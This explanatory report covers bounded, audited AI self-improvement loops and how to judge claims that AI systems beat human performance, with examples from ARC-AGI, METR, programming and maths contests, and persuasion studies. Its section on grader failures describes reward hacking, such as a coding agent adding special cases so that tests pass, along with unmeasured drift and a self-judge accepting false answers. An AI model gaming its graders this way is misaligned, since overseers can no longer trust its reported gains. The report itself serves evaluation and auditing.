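# Bounded, Audited Self-Improvement of AI Systems and the Tasks Where They Already Exceed Human Performance

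## What bounded, audited self-improvement means

AI self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps to produce a better version of itself. For example, a game program can practise against copies of itself, a language model can train on its own solutions to mathematics problems after something has graded them, and a programming assistant can rewrite the code it runs on. In each case, the system proposes a change to itself or its successor, something grades the change, and the change is kept or discarded. This cycle is called the self-improvement loop. The loop is bounded when people fix in advance what it may change, what it may access, and how much time, money and computing it may use. It is audited when people or systems outside its control record and check its work.

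### The four steps

The loop proposes a change, grades it, accepts or rejects it, and records the result. Samuel's 1959 paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, describes a program that already had all four steps. The program played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its formula for judging board positions after each move, while Beta kept the same formula for the whole game. A part of the program separate from both players determined which one had won or was ahead. If it was Alpha, Beta received Alpha's formula. If it was Beta, Alpha received a black mark, and after three marks the program drastically changed Alpha's formula. Samuel could also manually return the program to an earlier state, which engineers now call a rollback.

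The grader is whatever scores a proposed change, whether a proof checker, a test suite, a game result, a learned model or a person. The acceptance test is the rule that decides whether the change replaces the current version. The record is necessary both for auditing changes and for restoring an earlier version.

Samuel's program also had firm bounds. Its formula used 16 terms at a time from a list of 38, and the program could reweight them or swap them for others on the list. It could not change a separate term that compared the two sides' pieces, because that term defined the task. Samuel explained that if someone reversed this term's sign, the program would play to lose its pieces, and learning would make it better at give-away checkers instead of correcting the mistake.

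Most loops today work on large language models, where two things can change, the weights and the scaffold. The weights are the numbers inside the model that training sets. The scaffold (many engineers say harness) is the code, prompts, memory and tools around the model. It turns the model into an agent, which uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal. In their survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) write the agent at time *t* as a pair, A_t = (θ_t, Σ_t), with θ for the weights and Σ for the scaffold. They count an update to θ or Σ as self-improvement only if the agent's own activity causes it and it lasts beyond the current task. Scaffold changes are usually quicker and easier to undo, while weight changes take more computing and affect everything the model does. A common way to change the weights is reinforcement learning, which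 makes actions that earned higher scores more likely.

### What changes, and who checks it

The broadest survey of this work, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), collects 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and sorts them by what improves and by who validates the improvement. It groups changes to a single answer with changes to the scaffold. Separating the two gives five kinds of loop.

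| What changes | What the loop does | How long the change lasts | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single answer | The model drafts, criticises and redrafts, with its weights fixed | Until the task ends | 393, including the scaffold papers |
| The scaffold | The agent edits its own prompts, memory, tools or control code | Until someone edits or reverts it | Within the 393 |
| The weights | The model trains on its own solutions, scores or problems | In every later use of that model | 340 |
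| The grader | The system improves the judge, test or scoring guide that defines "better" | As long as that grader stays in use | 318 |
| The research process | Agents propose hypotheses, run experiments and look for new algorithms | In later systems that use the results | 139 |

The other 60 papers deal with theory, limits and safety. The counts give only a rough idea of where researchers are working, because Chen and colleagues gathered a sample through search queries, sorted it largely by keyword rules and had one annotator correct the result. The sample includes work done inside companies only if they published it.

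Whether the top row of the table counts as self-improvement is disputed. Redrafting one answer carries nothing over to the next task, so it fails the definition that Ren and colleagues use, though the survey includes it. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reports a census of 114 studies with a working improvement loop. In 90 of them, the researchers describe their own system as recursively self-improving, but only 4 of those 90 systems are limited to improving the current answer.

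The loops in the bottom row are meant to improve AI research itself. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes this as pointing the research process at itself, and says it is unclear how well such loops raise the efficiency of frontier research. Whether they make a whole laboratory move faster is a separate question.

The survey distinguishes three arrangements by who validates the improvement. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change, as a programmer does with code suggested by an assistant. With a human on the loop, an automatic grader produces the scores, and people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes without human review. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers use the human-on-the-loop arrangement.

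A closed loop can still be bounded. The survey's most striking case is A-Evolve-Training, a system that handled post-training (the later stages of training, after a model has learned from bulk text) for a 30-billion-parameter model. Over four rounds and several weeks, it proposed changes to data and method, launched the training runs, and used the results to decide what to keep, with no human in the loop. But people had chosen the objective and the space of changes it could search.

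### Bounded refinement and open-ended recursion

The survey's main distinction is between bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed external grader, and open-ended recursive self-improvement, which also changes the criteria or mechanism of improvement and has no fixed external standard. With a fixed grader, scores from the first and fiftieth rounds are on the same scale. If the loop can rewrite its grader, the scores may not be comparable, and they could rise only because the grader has become more lenient.

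The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic account of open-ended self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design successors better than itself.

Recursive self-improvement is improvement in which each version is better at producing the next, and it can be bounded. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that it need not involve one program rewriting itself. A research group of agents, people, automated graders and computers would qualify, as long as the gains from one cycle added to its capacity for further gains. A growing share of AI labour in the group would not be enough on its own. Ren and colleagues trace the phrase "bounded recursive self-improvement" to work by Nivel and colleagues in 2013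 on systems that modify themselves under constraints their designers impose. They do not call Samuel's program a self-improving system, because its play changed but its learning algorithm never did.

In the census by Chen and colleagues, 26 of the 90 studies claim that their "improver", the procedure that proposes changes, got better. A higher final score cannot establish this, because a late improver works on a different system from an early one, and that system may be easier to improve. The direct test for recursion in this sense is to give the old and new improvers the same starting system and budget, then compare what they produce. Only 4 of the 26 studies did this. In one of them, MetaRSI, the updated improver added 7.2 points to a released system, while the original added 4.9. The updated improver did better in this test, but a single comparison is weak evidence about whether such gains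 would keep growing.

### Why the grader matters more as the system gets better

Self-improvement is much easier to supervise when the supervisors can see for themselves whether a new version is better. They often can at tasks where they outperform the system, but successful self-improvement will sometimes make the system better than they are. Samuel reported that a program could learn to play better checkers than the person who wrote it in 8 or 10 hours of machine play.

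A claim like that depends on its human baseline, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same task under stated conditions. Samuel's baseline group was only himself. Because he was weaker than the program, he could not tell by looking at a strange move whether it was a blunder or a good idea he had missed. He had two other checks. He could switch off the learning, have the program follow recorded games, and compare its choices with the moves checkers masters recommended, or he could have it play human opponents. The comparison with the masters worked because some people still played better than the program. Where nobody outperforms the system, expert opinion is no longer a reliable check either, and oversight has to depend on the grader and the audit.

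Self-improving systems can fail in ways that the scores don't show. Reward hacking raises the score without doing what the score was meant to measure, as when a coding agent adds special cases to pass the tests but doesn't fix the bug. Drift is a gradual change, from round to round, in behaviour that the grader does not measure, so it may not lower the score.

An audit therefore needs tasks that played no part in choosing the changes, and it also needs a grader that does not share the first grader's mistakes. Chen and colleagues cite a self-play experiment in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while a hidden check against exact solutions showed no gain in accuracy. Judges from other model families accepted the false answers too. A second opinion from a different model would have been no protection there, whereas the exact solutions exposed the problem at once.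 (Graders differ widely in how far anyone can trust them, from formal proof checkers at one end to a model's confidence in itself at the other.)

Published practice falls well short of this. In the census, 60% of the 90 studies tested the final system on tasks unused for selection, and 22% audited two or more complete reruns of the loop. These figures rely largely on an AI assistant's coding of the studies and are probably too high. In a random sample that human readers coded and adjudicated, the shares were 45% and 14%.

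### A coding agent with 80 variants

A constructed example shows how far a self-improvement loop can mislead an honest operator, even without hacking or drift. Suppose a coding agent solves 50% of its tasks. Its bounds allow it to rewrite its scaffold but not to touch its weights or its grader. The agent proposes 80 variants of the scaffold, one after another. A test suite scores each variant on the same 60 development tasks, and the acceptance test replaces the current version with any variant that solves more of them. Another 500 tasks form the held-out test, which is used only to check whether a gain is real. Neither the agent nor the acceptance test can use those tasks.

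Now suppose that none of the 80 variants is any better than the original. Each solves any given task half the time, independently of the others. A typical variant solves about 30 of the 60 tasks, but luck spreads the scores, and the loop keeps the luckiest. Chen and colleagues work out this case in general. If the loop scores the original and N useless proposals, and the noise in the scores is roughly normal with standard deviation σ, the expected false gain is

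σ × m_{N+1},

where m_{N+1} is the expected maximum of N + 1 draws from a standard normal distribution. For the coding agent σ is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 60), or about 6.5 percentage points, and m₈₁ is about 2.4. The product is close to 16 points. So the operator sees an agent that has climbed from 50% to about 66%, with a log of three or four accepted improvements along the way, and the agent is exactly as good as it was at the start.

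The false gain grows with the number of candidates the loop scores, regardless of how many rounds they are split into. The number of accepted changes is also a poor guide. In the general case, 25 useless proposals yield 2.9 acceptances on average, and 1,000 yield 6.5.

This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Real variants of one agent tend to fail on the same tasks, so their scores move together and the false gain is smaller. If their errors coincided perfectly, the loop would accept nothing. The 16 points are a reference for judging a reported gain, and an operator could get a better figure for a particular loop by running it with shuffled feedback or with proposals that cannot help.

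The 500 locked tasks give a more direct test. A score on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 2.2 points for an agent near 50%, so an agent that really solved 66% would be easy to tell apart from one that still solved half. This works only while the tasks stay locked. If the operator scores several versions on them and keeps the best one, they become development tasks, and the choice has the same flaw as before.

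## How to judge a claim that a system outperforms people

A held-out test can show that an agent has improved, but showing that it outperforms people requires people to take the test too. Someone has to choose them, pay them and decide which tools they may use. Most papers on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, skip this step. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of such papers, counted 146 that gave a human baseline and 305 that did not. Even with a baseline, "superhuman" on many benchmarks means only that a model beat the average human accuracy, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out.

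### Which people

Whether a system outperforms people can depend heavily on which people it is compared with, and ARC-AGI-2 is a good example. Each of its puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's own results table lists a score of 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra, a model the company released in September 2026. That score is usually compared with the average test-taker's, which is about 60%.

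That average comes from *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), which tested 407 people from many occupations, each working alone at a computer. They earned $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they got right. They made 13,405 attempts at test grids and succeeded in 62% of them, though many of those puzzles never entered the final benchmark. The paper also gives 66% for all attempted test grids and 75% when it aggregates the results by task. Any view of a task that lasted more than five seconds counted as an attempt, so someone who skipped a hard puzzle after ten seconds had failed it. The time limit and the $5 reward made skipping sensible, which may have pulled the average below what the same people could do with more patience.

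GPT-6 Astra's reported score beats all three averages. However, each puzzle in the benchmark was solved by at least two people, so people as a group score 100%, which is higher than the model's score. The group score was guaranteed to be 100% because Chollet and colleagues dropped any candidate puzzle that fewer than two people had solved. It also pools results from the 2 to 10 people who tried each puzzle. If ten people each had an independent 62% chance of solving a puzzle, at least two of them would solve it 99.9% of the time. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of the easier ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, found that when about ten people tried each puzzle, 98.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one person.

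A pooled score is good evidence that a puzzle is solvable, but it does not measure what any one person can do. A naturalameasure of individual ability is the performance of the best solvers, and the closest available data come from two people who scored 97% and 98% on the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks. GPT-6 Astra's 95.0% therefore supports the claim that it is better at these puzzles than the average paid member of the public, but leaves open how it compares with the best human solvers.

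The public is a reasonable baseline group for puzzles that need no training, but a claim about specialised work needs a baseline of specialists, because people who don't do the job are easy to beat. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, lists the details readers need about the group: how many people took part, their qualifications, how the evaluators recruited them, which resources they had, and how their test differed from the model's. Under this standard, a developer with no human baseline has to explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible.

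### Whether both sides had the same set-up

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static puzzles with small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model on the same games.

The difference is in the scaffold. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. Its Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories so that the model can keep using them. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort.

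| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Each headline score is the best of six. At the same setting, max, the gap is between 62.7% and 98.6%, which is still enormous.

Which column to use depends on the comparison. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely shared claim that compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where the comparable figure for Astra was 62.7%. TNW had made the same mistake in its own launch coverage. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that retaining reasoning and compressing histories made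 a large difference for Sol too.

The Provider Adapter is arguably the fairer choice for a comparison with people, because human players also keep their train of thought from one move to the next. This holds only if the scaffold is general. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the benchmark, describes a scaffold that researchers designed around three of the public games. On a variant of another game, it raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1%. On yet another, the model scored 0.0% with or without the scaffold. A high score with such a scaffold partly measures its designers' understanding of the games.

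The scoring rule matters too. ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of actions a system takes on each level, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*. Apart from a cap on the credit for beating the baseline, a completed level earns

(*h* / *a*)²,

and an unfinished level earns nothing. Later levels carry more weight. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets 25% for the level, and 62.7% is not the share of games won. A system could get that score by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or by matching the baseline on some levels and never finishing others.

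A typical person would not score 100%. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, with ten people on each game, and based each level's baseline on the median player among those who completed it, excluding those who got stuck. A game could enter the benchmark even if only two of its ten players finished it.

The action counts give a more direct comparison. With the Provider Adapter at max effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This is strong evidence for the narrow claim that the model learns these games in fewer moves than people who finish them. However, the 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while the human players cost roughly $13 per attempted game before bonuses. The human players had no scratch pad and could not run code, so ARC Prize treats a further run in which Astra wrote its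 own game-solving programs as a result for the model and its tools together.

### How the budget changes the winner

RE-Bench, which the evaluation nonprofit METR released in 2024, gave AI agents and human experts the same machine-learning research problems. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes them as problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. The agents led when both sides had two hours, but the experts led when both had 32, so either side could accurately be reported as the winner, depending on the time budget. The models tested are now long out of date, but the time budget still matters in judging such comparisons.

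METR has since introduced a metric based on money instead of hours, the "expenditure horizon". The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget at which an AI agent and human researchers achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more with smaller budgets, and people achieve more with larger ones. METR measured this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 documented steps. METR estimated that each 1% speedup took people about 16 hours of work, or around $2,500 at $150 an hour.

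Six models then started from a highly optimised version, each with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. Their estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real speedups of about 1% and 1.5%. The human side of this estimate is shaky because it rests on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's guesses about the effort behind each record. The test also predates GPT-6 Astra, so it is weak evidence of where the crossover lies now.

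### Practice, repeated tries and error bars

A system may have been trained on the test, or on something very close to it. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, by accident or on purpose. Its evidence includes a reasoning trace in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's code for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. This can happen even if the model was never trained on the private puzzles. A developer can have a model generate and solve similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning, which is itself a self-improvement loop.

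Practice on similar puzzles undermines a claim that a system is better than people at learning something new, particularly if the people had not prepared, but it doesn't undermine a claim that the system is better at the puzzles, just as practice doesn't disqualify a chess champion. Leaked test questions invalidate both claims. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) acknowledges some risk of leakage for the "semi-private" ARC-AGI-2 tasks, because testers have sent them to companies' models through commercial interfaces.

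Repeated tries can inflate a score just as badly. Suppose a system has a 30% chance of solving each task on each independent try. If a task counts as solved when any of ten tries succeeds, the score is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. This measure is fair only where something, such as a proof checker, can pick out the right answer without the answer key. Otherwise the user has ten answers and no good way to choose. ARC-AGI-2 uses a milder rule. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) explains that a test grid counts as solved if either of two guesses is correct.

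Then there is ordinary sampling error. For a score *p* on *n* independent tasks, the standard error is roughly √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If the 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2 came from the 120 semi-private tasks, its standard error would be about 2 points and the 95% interval would run from about 91% to 99%. That is far above even the most generous human average of 75%, but it could not separate the model from a person who scored 97%. The human figure has its own error, which depends on the number of people as well as the number of tasks, and a median over a handful of finishers can be very noisy. (Faulty test questions add errors that no interval covers.)

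### What an average can hide

A system can outperform people on average and still be too unreliable to work unsupervised. The best-known measure that accounts for reliability is METR's time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent is predicted to succeed with a given probability. METR reports it for success probabilities of 50% and 80%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. It runs an agent six times on every task, then fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the human time. One way to write such a curve, with *t* for the human time and *h* for the 50% horizon, is

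P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*),

where *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the probability is one half.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which copies the values from METR's data file, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, so the horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. Those two points imply a *k* of about 0.6, which puts the 90% horizon at roughly 18 minutes. The 99% horizon would be about 20 seconds, though that number only illustrates the shape of the curve. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

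The 80% figure is closer to what someone delegating work needs, but even 80% is low when a job requires several tasks to succeed. If a job has five tasks that must all succeed, and each has an independent 80% chance, the job succeeds 33% of the time. At 50% each, it succeeds 3% of the time.

A model succeeds about half the time on tasks as long as its 50% horizon, but its success rate can vary widely from task to task. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a range around the model's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would help only with the mixed group. An operator who knew which tasks were in each group could rely on the agent for a good deal of work, but the average doesn't show which tasks those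 are.

The horizon uses human time only as a measure of difficulty, so a 12-hour horizon does not show that the model beats professionals at 12-hour tasks. METR also leaves failed human attempts out of the times. According to the blog emptysqua.re, people in the original study failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran past eight hours, while the models had no time limit. METR says the professionals were new to each project, so someone who already knew the code would probably be faster. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calls the human sample exceedingly small and biased towards METR's peers.

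The error bars are also very wide for the most capable models. The 95% interval on Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little basis for an upper bound on its ability. The results also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) introduced a larger suite in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, though the models had not changed.

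In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The models did worse on tasks where success is harder to check. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

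Results from real work also give a much shorter horizon than METR's suite. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 agents inside the company completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, so an overall average would be a poor guide to either job. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such data that benchmark horizons badly overstate what agents can do in practice. The tasks and models differ too much for an exact comparison, but anyone planning to delegate work should give more weight to results from that kind of work than to a benchmark average.

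### A checklist for any headline

1. Who are the people: the public, working professionals or the best in the field? How many took the test, and is the human figure one person's typical score or the pooled result of a group?
2. Did they have a reason to try hard, and did they have the same time and tools as the system?
3. Do all the scores come from the same test set-up? If not, discard the comparison.
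4. What did each side spend, and would the winner change with ten times the budget?
5. Could the system have trained on these tasks, or on thousands like them?
6. How many tries, and how many settings, lie behind the reported score?
7. Is the gap larger than the error bars on both sides?
8. What is the success rate on the worst type of task, and how long a task can the system finish 80% of the time?

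## Tasks on which AI systems exceed human performance, and tasks on which they do not

Board games offer the clearest comparison between machines and people. Both sides play by the same rules, which determine the winner without expert judgment, and the human baseline is the strongest players alive. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one in 2016. Programs such as AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, have since become far stronger than human players.

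A program that beats every ordinary opponent can still lose to an unusual strategy. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an opponent trained specifically to exploit KataGo, a leading Go program. The opponent did not play Go well, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, and KataGo did not detect the threat to the ring until it was too late to save it. The same strategy worked on other superhuman Go programs, and human experts could use it to beat them consistently without a computer's help. Training KataGo to resist the attack did not remove the underlying weakness.

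A weakness like this can easily go unnoticed in an average win rate. Suppose a program wins 99.9% of games against ordinary play and 3% against one trick. If one opponent in 10,000 knows the trick, the program still wins 99.89% of its games overall, but an opponent who knows it wins almost every time. KataGo would therefore have passed a test made up of ordinary games, and it took people deliberately looking for a weakness to find this one.

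### Programming contests

Programming contests are nearly as easy to score as board games, because a computer runs each submitted program on hidden test cases. The 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) gave university teams five hours to solve 12 problems. OpenAI's system solved all 12, while the best human team solved 11. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025), the company said its system had the same problem file and time limit as the students, and an official ICPC judge evaluated its submissions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10, which would have placed it second among the university teams, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

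A lead of one problem in one contest is weak evidence. OpenAI's entry also combined GPT-5 with an experimental model, which chose the solutions to submit. According to the company's statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, the first answer was right on 11 problems, and the hardest took nine submissions.

The margin was much wider in July 2026 at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo, where 12 of the world's best competitive programmers faced an OpenAI system. The algorithm division requires exact solutions to mathematically difficult problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports final scores of 8,300 points for the system, which solved all five problems, and 4,300 for the best human. Two hours in, the system had failed several times on two problems, and it needed about three hours to solve the first of them. No human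 contestant solved problem C or problem E.

The other division sets an open-ended optimisation problem, where contestants compete for the best score. In 2025, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak narrowly beat OpenAI's model in this division. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the organisers chose the 2026 problem to favour people, but OpenAI still won. Dębiak guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match OpenAI's score.

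OpenAI sponsored the event, which is reason for some caution, but a second developer has reported a similar result in a different contest. Ginsburg (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, describes a system built on Nvidia's Nemotron models that scored 535.4 out of 600 on the problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. The top human scored 498.27. The system worked during the contest, under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions.

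Earlier tests on the IOI 2025 problems help explain where such scores come from. A smaller Nemotron model scored 130 points at first. Training on selected problems and worked solutions raised its score by 161 points to 291, and a scaffold that repeatedly generated, evaluated and refined solutions raised it by another 177 to 468.

The main doubt about all these contests is how much computing the AI systems used. Even under equal time limits, a developer can run many copies of a model in parallel, an advantage human contestants don't have. The results are strong evidence that the best systems can beat the best people at self-contained problems in a few hours, but they do not show that the systems do so at equal cost. Contest problems also differ from most programming jobs, where part of the work is finding out what the program should do.

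### Mathematics contests

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), contestants under 20 write proofs for six problems, and human graders award up to 42 points in total. In 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI each scored 35, enough for a gold medal. Dawn (2025) reports that the IMO's president confirmed Google's score, while OpenAI announced its own. Five human contestants outscored both systems with the full 42 points.

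In July 2026, two Chinese companies claimed perfect scores on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), Huawei for its system Celia and Xiaohongshu for its model dots-note-3.0. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that companies received the problems only after the human contestants had taken the exam, and had to submit answers within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said the IMO's organisers graded the solutions and no person had intervened. An investor, Deedy Das, gave the problems to four other models and reported 42 out of 42 for each. His test is much weaker evidence, because he announced the results himself on LinkedIn and the official graders were not involved.

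Seven of the 666 human contestants also scored 42, the maximum. So if the companies' claims are right, the systems tied with the best contestants. It would take harder problems to show whether either is better.

### Research mathematics

On an open problem, the natural human comparison is everyone who has tried to solve it. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes an especially impressive case, the planar unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. It asks how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number grows only barely faster than *n*, and more slowly than any fixed power

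n^(1+δ), with δ > 0.

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model refuted the conjecture by finding an infinite family of arrangements that reaches such a power. Any fixed δ above zero is enough, and the mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ = 0.014 works. OpenAI sent the proof privately to independent mathematicians, who checked it and wrote a 19-page companion paper.

In August, OpenAI published ten further results with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. Lean can establish that a proof follows from its axioms, but not that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in ordinary English, so someone still has to compare the two. OpenAI listed the twelve main formal statements so that readers can check those instead of 249 pages. But the release was labelled "agent-reviewed", and peer review had not yet begun.

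Proofs without a formal version are much harder to judge. In the First Proof project, mathematicians gave AI systems research problems chosen to require some originality, and Scientific American presents the outcome as showing AI's limitations. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the project's mathematicians, said in the magazine's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the team had learned how hard the answers were to check. The mathematician Daniel Litt complained that models overstate the known results they cite, or bury the crucial mistake in a tedious calculation. The First Proof team planned to hire anonymous reviewers for its second round.

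Reports of successes on famous problems also leave out the failures. A model that solves ten of the twelve open problems it tries is far more reliable than one that solves ten of ten thousand, though either would be useful. The published proofs show that AI systems can now do some mathematics that people had failed to do, but they don't show how often the systems succeed on research problems in general.

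### Speeding up training code

AI systems now far exceed human performance on at least one small part of AI development. When Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025 and that Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

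Anthropic warns that the 52x speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that nobody should read it as a real-world training speedup. On the NanoGPT speedrun, where volunteers had already removed most of the waste, the best model in METR's test sped up training by only about 1.5%. Anthropic's result is useful as a comparison between AI and humans on the same starting code, but the company ran the test itself, does not give the size of the human sample, and does not report what a person would achieve in a week.

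A second comparison from Anthropic covers a larger piece of research. The problem was whether a weak model could supervise the training of a stronger one. Researchers fixed a floor, the score of the weak supervisor alone, and a ceiling, the score of the strong model when it trained on correct answers. They then measured the share of the gap that a method recovered:

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

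Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents recovered 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring rule. The agents had perhaps ten times the researchers' working hours, and their result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The comparison is good evidence that agents can outperform a small team at raising a fixed score, but much weaker evidence that they found a generally better method.

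Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand high- and critical-severity software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, a security programme. This is a great deal of useful work, but Anthropic gives no figure for a team of people searching the same software with a similar budget. The count alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the model outperformed specialists, or by how much.

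### Persuasion

Researchers can measure persuasion by whether people change their minds, even though there is no right answer to check. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with either a person or an AI system, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The AI persuaders shifted attitudes by about 13 points more than the control conversation did, and by much more than any group of human persuaders did.

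| Human persuaders | How many | Shift against control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

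(The last lead comes from a comparison within one experiment, and the others pool several experiments.)

The human baselines were strong. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coached round, they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had a larger estimated effect than the AI.

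The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from volume. It replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6 points. Its checkable factual claims also fell, from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the human and AI groups, the average number of claims predicted persuasive effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell when a partner was making false claims.

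In the fourth experiment, an AI system and canvassers from a British fundraising firm each tried to persuade people to donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

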